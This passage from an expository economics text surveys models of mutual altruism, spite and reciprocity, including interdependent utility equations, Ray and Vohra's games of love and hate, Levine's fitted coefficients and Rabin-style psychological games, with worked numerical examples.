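Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and an outcome has a private utility of 10 for Ann and 4 for Bob. Then U = (10 + 2) / 0.75 = 16 and V = (4 + 5) / 0.75 = 12. Both are better off than their private utilities alone would make them. The two values are consistent because 16 is 10 plus half of 12, and 12 is 4 plus half of 16.

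One can also compute these overall utilities in rounds, as Jamison (2011) does in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*. Each player starts with their private payoff, then repeatedly adjusts their utility based on the other's current utility.

| Round | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 15.625 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 15.75 | 11.81 |
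| limit | 16 | 12 |

Ann's column is the running total of a series:

U = u + av + ab·u + ab·av + (ab)²·u + …
= 10 + 2 + 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.625 + …

The 10 is Ann's own benefit. The 2 is her pleasure that Bob has something he likes, and the 2.5 is her pleasure at his pleasure in her benefit. Each trip from Ann to Bob and back multiplies the contribution by ab. If both weights are positive and ab is below 1, the contributions shrink toward zero. If ab equals 1, they stay the same size, and if it is above 1, they grow.

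Only the product ab matters, so Ann can care about Bob twice as much as about herself (a = 2) as long as he cares about her less than half as much as about himself (b < 0.5). If one is kind and the other spiteful, ab is negative and 1 − ab is above 1, so there is always a solution. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, the same outcome gives Ann 9.6 and Bob −0.8. The conformist and the contrarian were stuck because they had no private utilities. Their equations would be U = V and V = −U, whose only solution is U = V = 0.

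For two agents with these equations and ab below 1, the loop hardly changes what either one does. The factor 1 / (1 − ab) is positive and the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect how Ann ranks outcomes. She ranks them by u + av, which doesn't depend on b. Bob's sympathy makes her happier, but she makes the same choices as someone who simply adds a times Bob's private utility to her own.

Jamison does find an effect from the other player's sympathy in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players can cooperate or defect. In his example, cooperating always lowers a player's own private payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 9. An altruist's overall utility is U = ½u + ½V, where u is his private payoff and V is the other player's overall utility. Facing an egoist, whose overall utility is just his private payoff, the altruist gains 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 by cooperating. Facing another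 altruist, the equations solve to U = ⅔u + ⅓v, where v is the other player's private payoff, and the gain is only 3 − 2 = 1. Cooperating with an egoist therefore takes less altruism, because an altruist who is defected against gets some utility from the defector's payoff. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on making the two weights sum to 1. This halves the weight an altruist gives his own private payoff, so there is less of it for the other player to care about. If the weight on u is instead fixed at 1, so that U = u + aV, the effect disappears.

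### Whether to count the other's sympathy

Ann's 16 includes her pleasure at Bob's pleasure at her own good fortune, which seems to count the same thing twice. Bell and Keeney, two decision analysts, therefore recommended that an altruist count only the other person's private value. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, prefer to count the other's overall value. They argue that if Ann cares about Bob's well-being, she has no reason to leave out the part that comes from his caring about others, and that people may find it easier to judge someone's overall well-being than the benefit he gets from one particular thing. They also give conditions under which the mutual dependence can be eliminated, so that each person's value depends only on the private values.

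The dispute matters little for Ann's own choices, since either view gives u + av, but it matters a lot when somebody adds up the utilities. Suppose a coffee machine costs 100. Ann would pay 40 to have it for herself and another 20 for the pleasure of Bob's having it, and Bob is in the same position. They should buy it only if the private amounts cover the price, and those total 80. Adding all four amounts gives 120, which wrongly favors buying. If they split the cost evenly, each pays 50 for something privately worth 40 and also regrets the other's loss. An uneven split is no better. If Ann pays 70 and Bob 30, she is down 30 and he is up 10, but both would be better off if they skipped the machine and she gave him 20. Bell and Keeney's worry is therefore justified for joint spending.

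The linear model also assumes that Ann's and Bob's utilities are on comparable scales. Dziewulski and Woźny show why this matters with an example in which a child prefers option 0 to option 1, and the parent's utility is the option's number plus the child's utility. If the child's utility is 0 for option 0 and −½ for option 1, the parent prefers option 1, with a total of ½ against 0. If the child's utilities are 0 and −2, the parent prefers option 0, even though the child's ranking is the same. This is why they work with rankings. But rankings don't show how much somebody minds, and the convergence of the series depends on that.

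### Three or more agents

With n agents, each adds a weighted sum of the others' overall utilities to a private one:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼUⱼ,

where the sum runs over everybody except i. In matrix form this is U = u + AU, and if the echoes die away the solution is U = u + Au + A²u + …, the same series as before.

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when such a system fixes a unique utility for everybody, and shows that one can study the well-behaved systems through matrices with a dominant diagonal. For non-negative weights, the condition is that one can find a positive number dᵢ for each agent such that

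dᵢ > Σ aᵢⱼdⱼ for every i.

With two agents, this requires d₁ > a·d₂ and d₂ > b·d₁. Both hold only if d₁/d₂ lies between a and 1/b, which is possible exactly when ab < 1. If every agent's weights on the others sum to less than 1, setting every dᵢ to 1 satisfies the condition.

In a larger group, each agent can give less weight to each of the others. If all n members care equally about one another, each weight has to stay below 1/(n − 1). A weight of 0.5 therefore works for Ann and Bob but fails if Cleo joins them and all three use it. Adding up their three equations gives total U = total u + total U, which has no solution unless the private utilities sum to zero.

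Bergstrom extends the theory to infinitely many agents to study families in which each generation cares about both its parents and its children. If the weight on parents is a and the weight on children is b, the system is well behaved when a + b is below 1. Each generation then cares about the consumption of all its ancestors and descendants, with weights that fall by a constant factor per generation. Concern for a great-grandchild doesn't have to be assumed, because it follows from each generation caring about its children.

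### When Ann has to guess

All of this assumes that Ann and Bob know each other's utilities. Suppose instead that each responds to what they *expect* the other's utility to be. Write E_A for Ann's expectation and E_B for Bob's, and suppose both know the weights. Then U = u + a·E_A[V] and V = v + b·E_B[U], and repeated substitution gives

U = u + a·E_A[v] + ab·E_A E_B[u] + a²b·E_A E_B E_A[v] + …

The second term is Ann's first-order belief about what the outcome is worth to Bob. The third is her second-order belief about what Bob thinks it is worth to her. With weights of 0.5, the first-order belief counts for 0.5, the second-order for 0.25, the third-order for 0.125, and so on.

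The earlier outcome is worth 10 to Ann and 4 to Bob. If Bob is convinced that it is worth only 6 to her, and takes this to be common belief between them, his overall utility is (4 + 3) / 0.75, or about 9.33. If Ann knows all this about him, hers is 10 + 4.67 = 14.67 instead of 16, so his error of 4 lowers her overall utility by 1.33.

If both weights are at most c in size, with c below 1, and no private utility is larger than M, then leaving out all beliefs above order k changes U by at most Mcᵏ⁺¹/(1 − c). For c = 0.5 and M = 10, stopping after the fifth order changes Ann's utility by at most about 0.3. So in this model it is safe to cut off the regress of beliefs about beliefs. This is not true in the door example, where Ann wants the door open exactly if she thinks Bob does. That yes-or-no rule has no weight below 1, so a change at any level carries through without shrinking.

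Ann and Bob may also be unsure of the weights. Bob may not know, for example, whether Ann likes him. Jamison suggests analyzing this uncertainty with the standard tools for games of incomplete information, and points out that a player may or may not benefit from revealing how much he cares.

### Three ways for the equations to fail

*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects three examples of failure from earlier work by the economist David Pearce and others.

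In the simplest example, Ann and Bob each have a utility equal to 1 plus the other's. Each would have to be happier than the other by 1, so there is no solution. This is the linear case with ab = 1, where a and b are the weights they place on each other's utility.

If each person's utility is instead the square root of the other's, there are two solutions, one with both at 0 and one with both at 1. Two people who love each other might therefore be miserable together or happy together. Jamison's rounds help choose between these solutions, but someone must first supply a starting point. From any positive starting point, however small, repeated square roots approach 1, so the pair stay at 0 only if they start exactly there.

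In the last example there is exactly one solution, and it is absurd. Let each person's utility be xᵢ plus *twice* the other's, where xᵢ is something i enjoys. Solving the equations gives

uᵢ = −(xᵢ + 2xⱼ) / 3.

Both people enjoy their x and wish each other well, yet both end up worse off when either x rises. Pearce explained the problem by supposing that x₁ falls by 1. That should lower u₁ by 1, then u₂ by 2, then u₁ by another 4, in a downward spiral that never reaches the "solution", where both are happier than before. Jamison makes the same point with an upward spiral. If both private payoffs are 1, the rounds run 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep rising without limit, while the fixed point is −1. Jamison therefore defines utilities as the limit of the rounds and rejects cases where there is no limit. A fixed point is only a consistent assignment of utilities, and two agents who respond to each other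 may be unable to reach it.

### Games of love and hate

So far nobody has chosen anything. Ray and Vohra add actions, and prove something unexpected about them. In their games each player's payoff is

uᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, u₋ᵢ),

where xᵢ is the player's own action and u₋ᵢ stands for everybody else's payoffs. What others do affects a player only through how well off it leaves them. Besides this, they make four assumptions:

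- Boundedness: for any choice of actions, if some payoffs are very large in size, whether positive or negative, applying the functions f brings the largest of them closer to zero. This rules out spirals.
- Uniqueness: for any choice of actions, exactly one set of payoffs solves the equations. Ray and Vohra call boundedness and uniqueness together "coherence".
- Subcoherence: the system stays coherent if one holds some players' payoffs fixed and solves for the rest.
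- Continuity: a small change in others' payoffs never makes a player's own payoff jump.

They prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which nobody gains by deviating alone, and it is Pareto optimal if no other set of actions would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Many games have Nash equilibria that are not Pareto optimal. The theorem holds whether the players love or hate each other, and even if Ann's feelings for Bob switch between positive and negative depending on how well he is doing.

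The proof has two steps. A deviation by Ann is naively profitable if it would raise her payoff with everyone else's payoffs held fixed. Others' payoffs generally do change, because they depend on Ann's and hers depends on theirs. But Ray and Vohra show that under their assumptions, a deviation is actually profitable exactly when it is naively profitable. The feedback between payoffs can enlarge or shrink Ann's gain but can't turn it into a loss.

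Suppose an equilibrium gives both players a payoff of 2, and some other pair of actions would give both 3. For simplicity, assume the game is symmetric, and let g(u) be the payoff a player gets from the better action when the other player's payoff is u. Since 3 solves the equations for the better pair, g(3) = 3. Switching to the better action alone isn't profitable at the equilibrium, so it isn't naively profitable either, which means g(2) ≤ 2. By boundedness, g(u) > u when u is a large enough negative number. Since g is continuous, g(u) = u for some u ≤ 2. This gives the better pair a second solution besides 3, which contradicts uniqueness, so no such equilibrium exists.

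With two players and no symmetry, the curves plotting each player's payoff against the other's cross twice. This graphical argument doesn't work for three or more players, so Ray and Vohra remove players one or several at a time until a single player is left. They need subcoherence for this step, and they construct a three-player game that is coherent but not subcoherent and has an inefficient equilibrium.

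Boundedness matters too. Suppose two enemies each have utility uᵢ = xᵢ − 2uⱼ, where xᵢ is the amount of whiskey i drinks, between 0 and 1. The unique solution is uᵢ = −xᵢ/3 + 2xⱼ/3. Drinking the full amount directly adds 1 to a player's utility, but the net effect is −⅓ after accounting for how the two utilities affect each other. Each player therefore does best by drinking nothing, and both end up with 0, although they would get ⅓ each if both drank the full amount.

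### Why the prisoner's dilemma escapes

The prisoner's dilemma has an inefficient equilibrium, so it must break one of the assumptions. In the version Ray and Vohra use, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, and if only one defects he gets 4 and the other gets 1. The obvious answer is that a player there cares about what the other *does*, not how the other feels. But one can disguise this. A cooperator whose opponent gets 3 must be facing a cooperator, and one whose opponent gets 4 must be facing a defector. The opponent's payoff reveals his action, so one can write the game with payoffs alone:

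f(cooperate, u) = 9 − 2u
f(defect, u) = 6 − 2u

These formulas reproduce all the payoffs in the game. They have the same form as the whiskey drinkers' formulas, with a weight of −2 on the other's payoff, so boundedness fails for the same reason. Any other continuous version must also fail, because the argument about g applies with cooperation as the better action, and a bounded version must therefore have a second solution for mutual cooperation. Ray and Vohra can restore coherence only by making the functions discontinuous. If a cooperator's payoff jumps to 4.5 whenever the other's exceeds 4.5, and a defector's jumps to 3 whenever the other's exceeds 3, every pair of actions has one solution again. They take this as a sign that continuity, which usually seems like a technicality, is a substantive condition here. It separates players who really respond to each other's well-being from players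 who only use it to infer what the other did.

The theorem covers less than its name suggests. Suppose Ann's payoff is her private utility plus *a* times Bob's payoff, and her private utility depends only on her own action. Then a naively profitable deviation is one that raises her private utility, so caring about Bob changes her payoff but not what she does. More generally, if all the players' feelings toward each other are positive, one set of payoffs is best for everybody, so they have nothing to disagree about.

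Ann's trip downstairs for the key is not a game of this kind, because the open door benefits Bob directly, so his private utility depends on her action. Most cases of goal adoption are like Ann's, because an agent adopts another's goal in order to act on it. Ray and Vohra don't claim that their games are common.

### When kindness does harm

When private utilities depend on what others do, altruism can lower total welfare. Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, used a simple game to show that altruistic agents can face coordination problems that selfish agents don't. Corts also found that total welfare can fall even without such problems if agents care about others but give more weight to themselves.

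A simple example reproduces the coordination problem. Ann and Bob are both at the office late, and each can go home or stay. If both go home, each gets a private utility of 2. If both stay, each gets 1. If only one goes home, that one gets 1.5, and the one left to finish the work alone gets −1. Selfish agents both go home, because going home is better for each of them whatever the other does, and this leads to the best outcome for both.

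If Ann and Bob each give the other's private utility a weight of 0.5, Ann ranks outcomes by her own private utility plus half of Bob's. If he stays, staying with him is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to her, and leaving him there is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. So she stays for his sake, and he stays for hers. Going home together is still an equilibrium, and they both prefer it, but neither can reach it by changing only their own choice.

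Ann and Bob's feelings are not the problem here, since the weights multiply to 0.25 and the equations have exactly one solution for every outcome. The premise that fails is that other people's actions matter only through those people's payoffs. When Ann leaves, Bob is left with the work, and that hurts him however she feels about it. The two results also use different standards. Corts measures total welfare, while Ray and Vohra's theorem guarantees only that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, which can hold even when total welfare is low. But staying late in the office example fails both standards.

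More sympathy doesn't reliably help or harm in such games. The same weight of 0.5 that keeps Ann and Bob at the office would make them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with Jamison's numbers, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the other's by 9. In all these models the weight is also fixed, so Ann would care about Bob just as much if he kept sneaking off home. Jamison suggests adding a reciprocal player, who adopts whatever attitude the other player has. But two such players are conformists about their attitudes, so they could either love or hate each other, and the rule doesn't determine which.

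## When preferences depend on what the other believes and intends

A player who responds in kind to another's attitude must work out what that attitude is, and the same act can express different attitudes. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, describe Cleo suddenly pushing Dan over. Dan might throw a bucket of water over her, but if he decides she was trying to hug him, he would rather forgive her.

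The same thing happens in the ultimatum game, where a proposer suggests how to divide some money and neither player gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (Sobel, 2005) compares two versions. In one, the proposer must keep either 80 or 20 out of 100. In the other, the proposer can also offer an equal split. A responder who is offered 20 has the same choice in both versions. She can accept, which leaves the proposer with 80, or reject, which leaves both with nothing. If her utility depends only on who ends up with what, she must answer the same way both times. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, responders were more likely to reject the 20 when the proposer could have offered half.

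James Cox found a similar effect with gifts. One person could send part of $10 to a stranger, who received three times the amount and could send some back. In a second treatment, the experimenters made the same transfers. Recipients returned more when a person had chosen to give, especially after large gifts. All transfers were anonymous, so nobody could improve their reputation by being generous. Sobel calls this intrinsic reciprocity and distinguishes it from instrumental reciprocity, where people repay a favour to keep a profitable relationship going.

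One could keep the ordinary utility function by redefining outcomes, so that "20 when half was available" differs from "20 when it wasn't". Sobel grants that this is logically possible but thinks it is not very useful, because each outcome would have to describe the whole game and what everybody expected. It is simpler to let Ann's concern for Bob depend on what she believes about him.

### Levine's model

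Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives every player i a coefficient aᵢ between −1 and 1, positive for altruists and negative for spiteful people. Player i then maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ + Σ [(aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ)] uⱼ,

where uᵢ is i's own money and the sum runs over the other players. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much people respond to each other's altruism. If λ is 0, the weight on j's money is just aᵢ. Nobody can observe anybody else's coefficient, so Ann has to use her expectation of Bob's.

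Suppose Ann's coefficient is 0.29 and λ is 0.45. She has just met Bob and assumes he has the average coefficient, which Levine estimates at −0.21. Her weight on his money is (0.29 − 0.45 × 0.21) / 1.45, or about 0.13, so she would pay up to $1.30 to give him $10. Then she learns that he is very spiteful, with a coefficient of −0.9. Her own coefficient stays the same, but her weight on his money becomes (0.29 − 0.45 × 0.9) / 1.45, or about −0.08, so she would now pay up to 80 cents to make him *lose* $10.

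Levine estimated the coefficients from an ultimatum experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. Players divided $10 or an equivalent sum, and Levine used only the last of ten rounds, when they had had time to learn. Rounded into three groups, the results were:

| Proposer demands | Share of proposers | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 28% | 100% |
| $6 | 52% | 82% |
| $7 | 20% | 65% |

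Levine assumed that altruistic, normal and spiteful people each made a different demand, and that responders come from the same population. If the spiteful responders, who are a fifth of the population, reject a demand of $6, about 80% accept it, which is close to the data. For 65% to accept a demand of $7, all the altruists and some of the normal types must accept, so normal types must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Accepting gives them $3 and the proposer $7, so their weight on the proposer's money is −3/7.

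This rules out λ = 0. If λ were 0, a normal type would also have the weight −3/7 as a proposer. Demanding $6 would be worth 0.8 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = $3.43 to her, and demanding $7 would be worth 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = $3.71. She should therefore demand $7, but in the data normal types demand $6. A weight negative enough to explain the rejections is too negative to explain the modest demands. A positive λ solves this because a demand of $7 reveals a spiteful proposer, and a normal responder puts a lower weight on his payoff than on a stranger's.

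The data allow a range of values, from which Levine chose λ = 0.45, −0.22 for normal types and −0.9 for spiteful ones. They say little about the altruists, so Levine took 0.29 from another experiment. These figures give the following weights on the other person's money:

| | Other is altruistic | Other is normal | Other is spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Normal | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
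| Spiteful | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

### How far the fit carries

The altruists' coefficient came from a centipede game, in which two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes 80% of the pot or passes, which doubles it. Selfish players should take at the first opportunity, but only 8% of players did. Of those who reached the last move, 18% passed, which left them $1.60 instead of $3.20 and gave the other player $6.40 instead of 80 cents. Levine used this last move to set the coefficient, so he could test the model on the earlier moves without adjusting anything. By Levine's model, players lost an average of 1.5 cents per game by departing from the best choice, compared with 14.5 cents by the selfish model.

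In a market experiment where nine buyers bid for one object, the price rose almost to the object's full value, as the selfish theory predicts. Levine's model gives the same prediction, because a spiteful buyer who bids low doesn't stop the sale and only misses out on the object. The model also roughly predicted total contributions to a common pool, although it implies that contributors should give all or none of their tokens, and most gave only part.

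Levine's model also failed to explain some results. People give money away in dictator games, where the recipient has no say, but under the model nobody should, because every weight is below 1. Hardly anyone was spiteful in a four-player contribution game that gave players the chance to be. Levine noted that these players had nothing to retaliate against, and took this as evidence that retaliation involves more than learning another player's type.

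The fitted population is also very willing to harm strangers. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objects that 72% of it would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 20% would pay more than 95 cents. These amounts are somewhat too high. For a stranger from the same population, Levine's formula gives about 22 cents for a normal type and 69 cents for a spiteful one. But even the lower amounts would imply a great deal of vandalism, and they conflict with other experiments. Charness and Rabin found that 73% of their subjects would give up 100 units so that somebody else could gain 400, which requires a weight of at least 0.25 on the other person's payoff, whereas even Levine's altruists put a weight of only 0.13 on a stranger's.

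Rotemberg proposes that most people are mildly altruistic but become angry when somebody proves less altruistic than they find acceptable. In the ultimatum game, the weight an angry responder puts on the proposer's payoff drops immediately to −1, so the responder would pay up to a dollar to reduce that payoff by a dollar. This explains why responders reject low offers without assuming that people are hostile to strangers. It does not easily explain why some proposers make offers so low that they reduce their own expected earnings. Rotemberg has to assume that these proposers enjoy the risk, and the experimental evidence for that is mixed.

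### Preferences over beliefs

In Levine's model, if Ann already knows Bob's coefficient, nothing he does can change how much she cares about him. Rabin (1993) showed why this is too rigid with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets 0. To cooperate with a cooperator, Ann must give up 2 so that Bob gains 4, so she must weight his payoff at least ½ as much as her own. To cooperate with a defector, she must give up 1 so that Bob gains 5, which requires a weight of only ⅕. Any fixed weight that makes Ann return cooperation would therefore also make her cooperate with a defector. To cooperate only with cooperators, she must care less about Bob when he defects.

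Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, also argued that no utility function over actions alone could represent such preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob want to spend the evening together, but she prefers the opera and he prefers the boxing. Bob goes to the boxing. If Ann thinks he expected her to join him, she goes too. If she thinks he expected her at the opera and went to the boxing anyway, she may be offended enough to stay at the opera, even though it spoils her own evening. Bob's action is the same in both cases, but Ann strictly prefers a different action in each because her second-order belief, her belief about what he believed she would do, is different.

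Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989) had supplied the tool for this. In their *psychological games*, a player's utility depends on how the game goes and also on her beliefs, including her beliefs about the other's beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg illustrate the idea with Abi, who takes a taxi and feels guilty if she tips less than the driver expects. If she has w dollars, tips m, and thinks the driver expects μ, her utility is

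w − m − 2 × max(μ − m, 0).

Each dollar she tips below μ saves her one dollar but adds guilt that she weighs as a two-dollar loss, so she tips exactly μ. An equilibrium requires μ to be correct, which is possible for any tip she can afford. For example, she tips $5 if she thinks he expects $5, but nothing if she thinks he expects nothing.

The 1989 framework lets only a player's own beliefs affect her utility, and only those she holds before play begins. Battigalli and Dufwenberg removed both limits. To see why updated beliefs matter, suppose Ann can keep $1 or trust Bob with it. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives them $2 each, or grab $4 and leave her nothing. Grabbing makes him feel guilty in proportion to β, his estimate of the probability Ann assigned to his sharing, so grabbing is worth 4 − 5β to him. Before Ann moves, β might be 0.1, which makes grabbing worth 3.5. But if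 Ann cares only about her own money, she trusts Bob only if she thinks the probability that he will share is at least ½. Once she has trusted him, he should therefore raise β to at least ½. Grabbing is then worth at most 1.5, so he shares.

The clearest example of a preference that depends on other people's beliefs is the desire to look good. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had subjects roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. About 35% reported the best-paid number and 25% the next best, where honesty would give 16.7% for each. In *Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2019) explain this by a dislike of being thought a cheat. If the audience expected honesty, a false report of the best number would raise no suspicion, so people would lie. If the audience expected everybody to claim the best number, anyone who cared enough about suspicion would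 report a lower-paid one. Their account therefore predicts partial lying. When other researchers let the audience see the true roll, behaviour changed in the direction this account predicts, although the payments for each report were the same.

### Kindness in a prisoner's dilemma

Rabin measures how kind Bob is to Ann by comparing what he gives her with what he could have given her. Her *equitable payoff* is halfway between the most and the least he could give her, where the least leaves out choices that are wasteful, meaning that another choice would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. Then

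Bob's kindness = (what he gives Ann − her equitable payoff) / (the most he could give her − the least he could give her),

where the least in the denominator does include wasteful choices. All of this depends on what Bob thinks Ann will do, so to judge his kindness she needs a second-order belief. If k is his kindness as she sees it, f is her kindness to him, and π is her material payoff, her utility is

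U = π + k × (1 + f).

If k is positive, she gains from being kind to Bob, and if it is negative, she gains from being unkind.

Take the same prisoner's dilemma with every payoff divided by five. Mutual cooperation then gives 0.8 each, mutual defection gives 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 1.2 while the other gets 0. If Bob expects Ann to cooperate, he can give her 0.8 or 0, so her equitable payoff is 0.4. Cooperating has a kindness of (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = ½, and defecting has −½. If he expects her to defect, he can give her 1.2 or 0.2, and the two kindness values are again ½ and −½. Ann's utilities are as follows:

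| What Ann believes | If she cooperates | If she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bob cooperates and expects her to | 0.8 + ½ × 1½ = 1.55 | 1.2 + ½ × ½ = 1.45 |
| Bob defects and expects her to | 0 − ½ × 1½ = −0.75 | 0.2 − ½ × ½ = −0.05 |

She cooperates in the first row and defects in the second. Bob's position is the same, so there is a cooperative equilibrium and a hostile one. The hostile one exists at any stakes, but the cooperative one exists only when the payoffs are below a quarter of the original 4, 6, 0 and 1. At higher stakes, the material gain from defecting outweighs the pleasure of returning a kindness. Rabin doesn't specify units for the material payoffs, and he calls his results in such examples only qualitative.

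Now suppose somebody forces Bob to cooperate. Because he has only one option, his kindness is zero. Ann gets the same money from his cooperation as before, but she has no reason to be grateful for it, so she defects.

In *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger extended the theory to games in which players move in turn. They also changed which choices count as wasteful, which affects whether self-interested generosity is kind. In *Modelling Kindness* (2018), they describe a firm that chooses a wage of 0 or 1, after which a worker chooses an effort of 0 or 1. The firm earns twice the effort minus the wage, and the worker gets twice the wage minus the effort. Suppose the firm pays the high wage because it expects high effort in return. Both get 1 if the worker does work hard, whereas a low wage and low effort would give both 0. By Rabin's definition the low wage is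 wasteful, so the high wage isn't kind, and the worker has no reason to work hard in return.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger count a choice as wasteful only if it would be wasteful whatever the other player did. The low wage is not wasteful by this definition, since the firm would profit from it if the worker worked hard regardless. The high wage is therefore kind, and a worker who cares enough about reciprocity returns the kindness. This fits experiments in which workers reciprocate good wages, and it fits ordinary life, where we can think a friend kind even if he expects to benefit from the friendship. In terms of goal adoption, the firm serves the worker's interests as a means to profit, and she can still reciprocate out of gratitude.

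In *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007) tested the theory and asked players for their first- and second-order beliefs. About 80% of first movers made the choice that was best for their own money, for reciprocity or for both. This is weak evidence for reciprocity because it includes purely selfish choices. Nearly all the other first movers were kinder than the theory allows. Second movers behaved as the theory predicts.

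### Wanting to surprise somebody

Game theorists usually handle uncertainty about other players with Bayesian games. Each player has a type, a label that summarises everything relevant about her, including her beliefs about the others' types. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) explains why types can't always represent the beliefs that reciprocity depends on.

Some preferences about beliefs do fit. Suppose a teacher asks Ann a yes-or-no question and she has no idea of the answer. A right answer is worth 5 to her, a wrong one −5 and passing −2. If her classmate Bob knows the answer, a wrong guess is embarrassing and is worth −15 instead. If she thinks Bob doesn't know, she guesses, because guessing is worth 0 on average. If she thinks he does, she passes, because guessing is then worth −5 on average. Bob's type can include whether he knows the answer, because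 the answer is a fact that the game takes as given.

Suppose Ann wants to surprise Bob by doing whatever he doesn't expect. Her utility depends on his belief about her action, but types in a standard Bayesian game contain no beliefs about actions. If each type also specified the player's action, we couldn't check for an equilibrium, because that requires asking what a given type would gain by acting differently. Bjorndahl and colleagues therefore give each type an intended action, which others can have beliefs about, and let the player's actual action differ from it, though the two must match in equilibrium.

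Such an equilibrium may not exist. If Bob knows Ann's type, he knows what she intends, so whatever she intends, she can surprise him only by doing something else. But if Ann has two possible types that intend different things, and each is sure that Bob takes her for the other, both can carry out their intentions and expect to surprise him. Randomising doesn't always help. Bjorndahl and colleagues construct a game where Ann wants to go left unless Bob is certain that she will, in which case she wants to go right. If she intends to go right with any positive probability, he isn't certain that she will go left, so she should go left for sure. But then he is certain, so she should go right. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti proved that equilibria exist when utilities satisfy certain continuity and convexity conditions, but Ann's utility isn't continuous here because it jumps when Bob becomes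 certain.

### Two ways to stop the regress

Levine stops the regress by making Ann respond to a trait. Her weight on Bob's money depends on his coefficient, which is fixed before they meet, and not on his weight on hers. This shortcut isn't needed to get a definite answer. Suppose each player's weight did depend on the other's actual weight, with both coefficients known:

w_A = (a_A + λw_B) / (1 + λ)
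w_B = (a_B + λw_A) / (1 + λ).

A change in one weight changes the other by at most half as much, so the equations always have exactly one solution. With Levine's figures, the weights for an altruistic Ann and a spiteful Bob are about 0.01 and −0.62, compared with −0.08 and −0.53 in his table. Jamison's reciprocal players had no definite attitude because they copied each other completely and had no coefficients of their own.

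The trait also removes only part of the regress. To learn Bob's coefficient from his demand, Ann must know what each type would demand, which depends on what each type expects her to accept. Levine relies on equilibrium to determine these expectations, but the same fitted values also allow equilibria in which everybody demands $7 and others in which everybody demands $8. In those equilibria, Ann learns nothing about Bob's coefficient from his demand.

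In psychological games, the equilibrium also determines the players' preferences. Rabin's utility uses only first- and second-order beliefs, but Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti allow beliefs of every order, and their equilibrium requires all of them to match what the players actually do. This ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs at a fixed point, but doesn't determine which one. In the prisoner's dilemma, nothing about Ann or Bob determines whether they end up friends or enemies. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also question how players should judge someone who departs from the equilibrium. If the firm unexpectedly pays a low wage, it is odd for the worker to judge its motives as if it still held equilibrium beliefs.

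The two approaches can be combined. In *Reciprocity with Uncertainty About Others*, Sohn and Wu let players in a sequential reciprocity game be unsure of each other's motives. Gul and Pesendorfer define types whose preferences depend directly on one another's types.

### An adopted goal or a conditional one

Suppose Bob carried Ann's ladder this morning out of kindness, and now she fetches the key to a door he wants open. This looks like goal adoption. She helps because he was kind, but what she does depends on his goal, so if he had wanted coffee, she would have brought him coffee. Castelfranchi's definition requires her goal to depend on her belief that Bob wants the door open, and it does. Her goal also depends on her belief that he was kind, so she would drop it if she found out that he had carried the ladder only to see inside her office. If he had been unkind, she might want the door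 to stay shut *because* he wants it open.

But we can also say that Ann had a single goal all along, to treat people as they treat her. Rabin's utility function is the same before and after the favour, and only the beliefs that go into it change. Fetching the key is then a means of repaying Bob. Choices in games may not show which description is right, because many combinations of private preferences and weights on the other's payoff lead to the same behaviour, as Sobel points out.

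The formulas do differ on whether Ann is pleased if the caretaker opens the door before she sets out. In Levine's model she cares about how well Bob does, so if her weight on him is positive, she is pleased that he has what he wanted and that she is spared the walk. In Rabin's model she cares about her own kindness, and she can't be kind to Bob if he gets in whatever she does. With k = ½ as before, helping him would have been worth ½ × 1½ = 0.75 minus the effort of the walk, and now she gets only 0.5. Unless the effort of the walk is more than 0.25, she is sorry that the caretaker got there first. By this test, Ann has adopted Bob's goal in Levine's model, provided he is decent enough, while in Rabin's she has a standing goal of repaying kindness.

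Rotemberg cites a brain-imaging study by Tania Singer and colleagues, in which subjects watched somebody play a money game fairly or unfairly and then receive electric shocks. The subjects' brains showed a weaker empathic response to the pain of an unfair player. They weren't giving the shocks, so they were responding to what happened to the player, not to how they themselves treated him, which fits Levine's version better. But Chuan and Zhang (2025), in *Pay It Forward*, found that people who receive a gift may pass the kindness on to a stranger who had nothing to do with it. If Ann receives a gift from Bob and is then kind to Cleo, neither Bob's character nor his intentions can explain her kindness to Cleo, so she must have a more general goal.

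## Inferring a goal from behaviour, then helping or hindering it

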